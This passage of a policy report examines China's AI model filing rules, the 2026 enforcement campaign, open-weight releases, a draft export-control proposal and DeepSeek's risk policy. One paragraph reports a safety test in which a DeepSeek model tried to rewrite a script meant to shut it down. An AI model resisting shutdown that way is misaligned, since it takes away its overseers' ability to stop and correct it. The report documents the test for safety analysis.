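The closest available figure for the total number of models comes from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, cited by Bit Wise. In May 2024, 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models, about 45% of which had been through filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. Without those 60, the share filed would be at most about 56%. The other unfiled models include some still in the queue, some for internal or business use, and some their developers had dropped, in unknown proportions.

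### The 2026 campaign against unfiled products

On 30 April 2026, the CAC launched a campaign against missing filings and other abuses, planned to last four months, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). Registrations rose from about 25 a month before the campaign to 50 in the following four months and 112 in September and October. Filings rose too, but less steeply. This is what one would expect if inspectors were finding apps whose owners had thought the model developer's filing was enough. But the number of AI products was also growing, and we can't separate the two causes from the dates alone.

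The Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a notice of 6 July, gives the results of the campaign's first phase. The authorities dealt with about 14,000 AI products, removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, acted against more than 26,000 accounts, and took down over 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets. The notice does not break the 14,000 products down by violation, and the campaign also targeted weak content screening and missing labels on AI-made material.

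The first phase of a similar campaign in 2025 dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. The 2026 total is about four times as large, but many of the products may be very small. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that Shanghai alone took down about 2,700 AI agents in the 2025 campaign. Such a count can rise steeply without many more companies losing a product they depend on.

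Stricter app store checks may matter more to startups than the totals. In 2023 L-squared thought a small company could ignore the rules if it did not need an app store to find customers and never grew large enough for regulators to notice. Companies that do need an app store now find the rules harder to ignore. During the campaign Huawei added a special check of filings and AI labels to its app store review, and Yin and colleagues write that app stores have to verify compliance before they list a service. They add that the CAC is particularly likely to take down an unfiled service if it has many users or produces illegal content.

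## Since 2025: why open-weight releases escaped filing, and new limits on them

Apple and Mercedes-Benz went through filing because each wanted to run a service for Chinese users. A lab that only publishes a model's weights puts files online, and the people who download them run the model themselves. The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the mainland public, so the lab has nothing to file. If the lab also runs a chatbot on the model for Chinese users, it must file the chatbot.

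Open-weight releases escape filing because the Interim Measures regulate services, though the rules do not exempt open-weight models by name. The authorities can still intervene in other ways. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the government could certainly stop companies from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". The CAC has already acted against open publication, taking down nine open-source datasets in its 2026 campaign against AI abuses.

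### From R1 to Kimi K3

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek's own chatbot needed a filing, which the CAC had accepted by the end of March. Developers anywhere could download R1 without waiting for officials to test it, because the weights did not need the CAC's acceptance. Baidu had no comparable option in 2023 because it offered Ernie Bot only as a hosted service.

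*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese labs now publish their weights. By March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives and formed the largest family on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A developer in Brazil or Germany who adapts Qwen for local customers has no reason to deal with the CAC. By August 2026 the open releases also included DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese language model to rank among the top three in the world on leading benchmarks, according to Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post. The legal gap therefore covers some of China's strongest models as well as small research projects.

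Labs probably did not publish their weights mainly to avoid the regulator. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, recounts that open-weight models quickly became central once Chinese labs began racing to answer ChatGPT. Webster lists commercial motives for open releases, which attract investors and talent and let a lab with too few chips reach users it could not serve itself. Publishing the weights also does little to help a lab offer an app to the Chinese public, since the app still has to be filed. The gap in the filing rules mainly saves labs time in reaching foreign users and developers who run models themselves.

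### Hosting another lab's weights

A Chinese company that downloads R1 and offers it to the public becomes a service provider, and it can't rely on DeepSeek's filing alone. Zhu (朱) and Lü (吕) explain that the regulator wants to know both who made a model and which products offer it to the public. Users deal with the company whose name is on the product, even if another lab trained the model.

As with the tutoring app, the host should expect the full procedure if the model is unfiled or if the host has substantially retrained it. If the model is filed and unmodified, registration may be enough. The CAC's notices allow registration for apps that directly call a filed model "through an API or other means", and an unmodified copy on the company's own servers could plausibly count as "other means". 朱 and 吕 warn that even a company that uses an API may have to file if the model it calls is unfiled.

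A developer can publish new weights before it has filed any service that uses them. A host that puts the new model online the same day can't assume that an earlier filing, perhaps for an older version, covers it.

This mattered in 2025, when many Chinese companies added DeepSeek's models to their products. The security standard's clause on filed foundation models applied until November of that year, and DeepSeek's filing let these companies meet it, at least for the version the filing covered. Registrations across all models roughly quadrupled during 2025, which suggests that many app owners went through the lighter procedure.

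It is harder to tell how local regulators treated companies that ran their own copies, because the published counts from the 2025 enforcement campaign do not separate products built on DeepSeek from the rest. 朱 and 吕 (2026) describe local inspectors who took a strict view even of an app that called a filed model by API, and a company that ran its own copy would have had a weaker argument for doing nothing.

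### Restrictions in the weights and on the server

A host that downloads a model gets only one of the two layers of content control that labs build for filing. The fine-tuning comes with the model because it is in the weights, but the screening software stays on the lab's servers.

Webster says that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights themselves at release". A lab that uses the same weights for its filed chatbot and its open release has an obvious reason to leave that training in place. Labs also filter chatbot answers on the server. In 2023 a user complained that DeepSeek's chatbot withdrew its answers about China, probably because a filter acted after the model had replied. Officials who test a chatbot through ordinary accounts see the combined effect of the weights and the filter, so a pass doesn't show how the weights would behave alone.

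A safety test from November 2026 shows how much difference the server layer can make. The research organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model did so in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters active, a 70% reduction. The reduction could be very different for political questions, which the test did not cover, because labs train their models specifically to refuse many of those.

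A Chinese host must add the missing layer itself to pass the filing tests. Users abroad and Chinese companies that run the model only for their own staff can leave it out.

### The argument over restricting open weights

In July 2026 several researchers thought Beijing might soon restrict open releases. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that China might come to find advanced models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". He was thinking of the cyber and biological risks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had raised that spring. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and had at first limited access to selected American organisations. Witzke argued that Beijing might make a similar decision if Chinese open-weight models became as capable.

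Officials had already met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to a Reuters report of 7 July summarised in Stratfor's *China* (2026). Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was leading talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. At that stage, these options were based on reported meetings and one unofficial proposal by legal scholars.

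In a speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi Jinping seemed to favour openness instead, calling on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster, writing a month later, thought people were reading too much into this. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, and Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thought Beijing wanted both openness and security and had not yet decided how to balance them.

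Webster also tried to explain why the government had let the releases continue. Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may bring customers to China's cloud companies, and undercut American rivals' prices while Washington is restricting China's access to chips. The government had to weigh these gains against two risks.

One risk was that dissidents might run an open model without censorship and use it to organise. Webster doubted that this worried officials much. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China must still use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, and the hardware to run the best models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. The hosted services that most people use are already tightly controlled. This reasoning is persuasive for mass mobilisation. It is less persuasive for small models that run on an ordinary computer,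 but those also help an organiser much less.

Webster took the cyber risk more seriously and thought it entirely plausible that it could push Beijing towards control, though it had not done so by August. A joint assessment by US and British government bodies had rated the leading Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber capability. Webster and Witzke therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both expected policy to depend on how dangerous the models became, and Webster was explaining why the danger had not yet been great enough to bring about controls.

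Others argued that Beijing could already control releases through filing. Lawfare described registration under the Interim Measures as a gate and a "survival condition" for AI companies. Compliance Week outlined how officials might use filing to control the release of a very capable model. They would first test it with government agencies and trusted institutions, then allow monitored API access, with real-name registration and logging written into the filing, and later allow a reduced version for consumers. Compliance Week considered open-weight release the hardest decision, because published weights can't be recalled and are China's most successful way of distributing its AI abroad.

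Filing gives the CAC less control over downloads than over hosted services. Under the present rules, a lab can publish weights without waiting for the CAC. Officials could still apply pressure indirectly, since the same lab usually wants the CAC to accept its chatbot filing and would be reluctant to anger the regulator. A formal control on weights needed another legal basis, and in October the government proposed one under its trade laws.

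### The October 2026 export proposal

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Their notice, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), invited comments until 15 November and introduced a temporary export registration with immediate effect. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The requirement also covers transfers already under way. This registration is separate from the CAC's lighter procedure for apps.

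A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three thresholds, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine 南风窗:

- training compute of at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capability among the top ten models in the world.

The draft would also prohibit exports of models offered as a service and trained on what the state classes as "core data", and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

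荣 puts Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below it, but 荣 counts it among the world's top ten, which would be enough for the draft to cover it. The ranking threshold is awkward for companies to plan around because a model can cross it in either direction when a competitor releases something new. Under the draft, exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

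The exemptions matter more to most labs than the thresholds. A commerce ministry spokesperson said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that offering a restricted model abroad through an API, app, website or online software would not count as exporting it. Installing the model locally abroad would count, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover weights that are already public, and that future open releases can also get automatic licences.

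The filing regime and the draft therefore apply to quite different activities:

| What a Chinese company does | CAC filing regime | October 2026 export draft, if the model is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Runs its own chatbot for the public in China | Filing | Not covered |
| Hosts another lab's weights for the public in China | Filing if the model is unfiled or substantially retrained; otherwise probably registration | Not covered |
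| Publishes new weights for anyone to download | Not covered | Automatic licence |
| Sells API access to customers abroad | Not covered | Not covered |
| Installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | Not covered | Licence |

The change looks small in practice for open releases, because the ministry says an automatic licence will let a company export almost as soon as it reports. It still seems significant in principle, because a lab with a restricted model would have to tell the government before publishing, which the Interim Measures never required. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of open models but is making clear that it can.

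A week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations, the first reported. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) translates the passage as saying that the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like official permission. The Chinese wording is closer to saying that they registered and then went ahead with open release and overseas licensing, which fits a registration better than an approval. The post does not name the models, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, so the claim rests on one account with an interest in calming the industry.

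Zhipu's GLM-5.3 weights were also public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), so the proposal had evidently not stopped open releases. Two lawyers from the law firm Dacheng who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had adjusted some of the AI criteria over several months as the industry developed. They said companies now mainly wanted clearer instructions.

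Comments closed on 15 November, but no final catalogue appears to have been published by early December. The temporary registration stays in force until one is.

### DeepSeek sets its own conditions

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe AI risks. The company said it would continue to release open weights, but it now treats them and its hosted services as separate channels. ChinaTechNews reports that each channel needs its own approval, so a model approved for the chatbot is not automatically approved for download. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes separate risk assessments and says an ethics committee decides on open release only for more capable models.

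DeepSeek says the separation is needed because the guardrails on its servers do not come with the downloaded weights, which also makes hosting someone else's weights difficult. Before it publishes a model, it will therefore test it without those guardrails for risks involving cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. These tests overlap little with the filing tests, much of which concerns political content.

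In each area DeepSeek compares the new model with the best existing ones and assigns it a level:

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models offered only as hosted services | Further risk analysis, mitigation, testing without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee |
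| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin below the company's risk limits |

A model's level depends on what other labs have released. If DeepSeek already has the strongest open-weight model in an area, any successor that is at least as capable there starts at L2. If a rival publishes a stronger model first, that successor could count as L1 and avoid the committee.

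The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including safety, legal, models and products, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek says the teams that evaluate safety will be independent of those that manage releases. The policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek will include with each future release a statement of the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing, but it has not promised to publish its full safety analysis for the most capable models. 刘 doubts that such voluntary commitments will necessarily hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.
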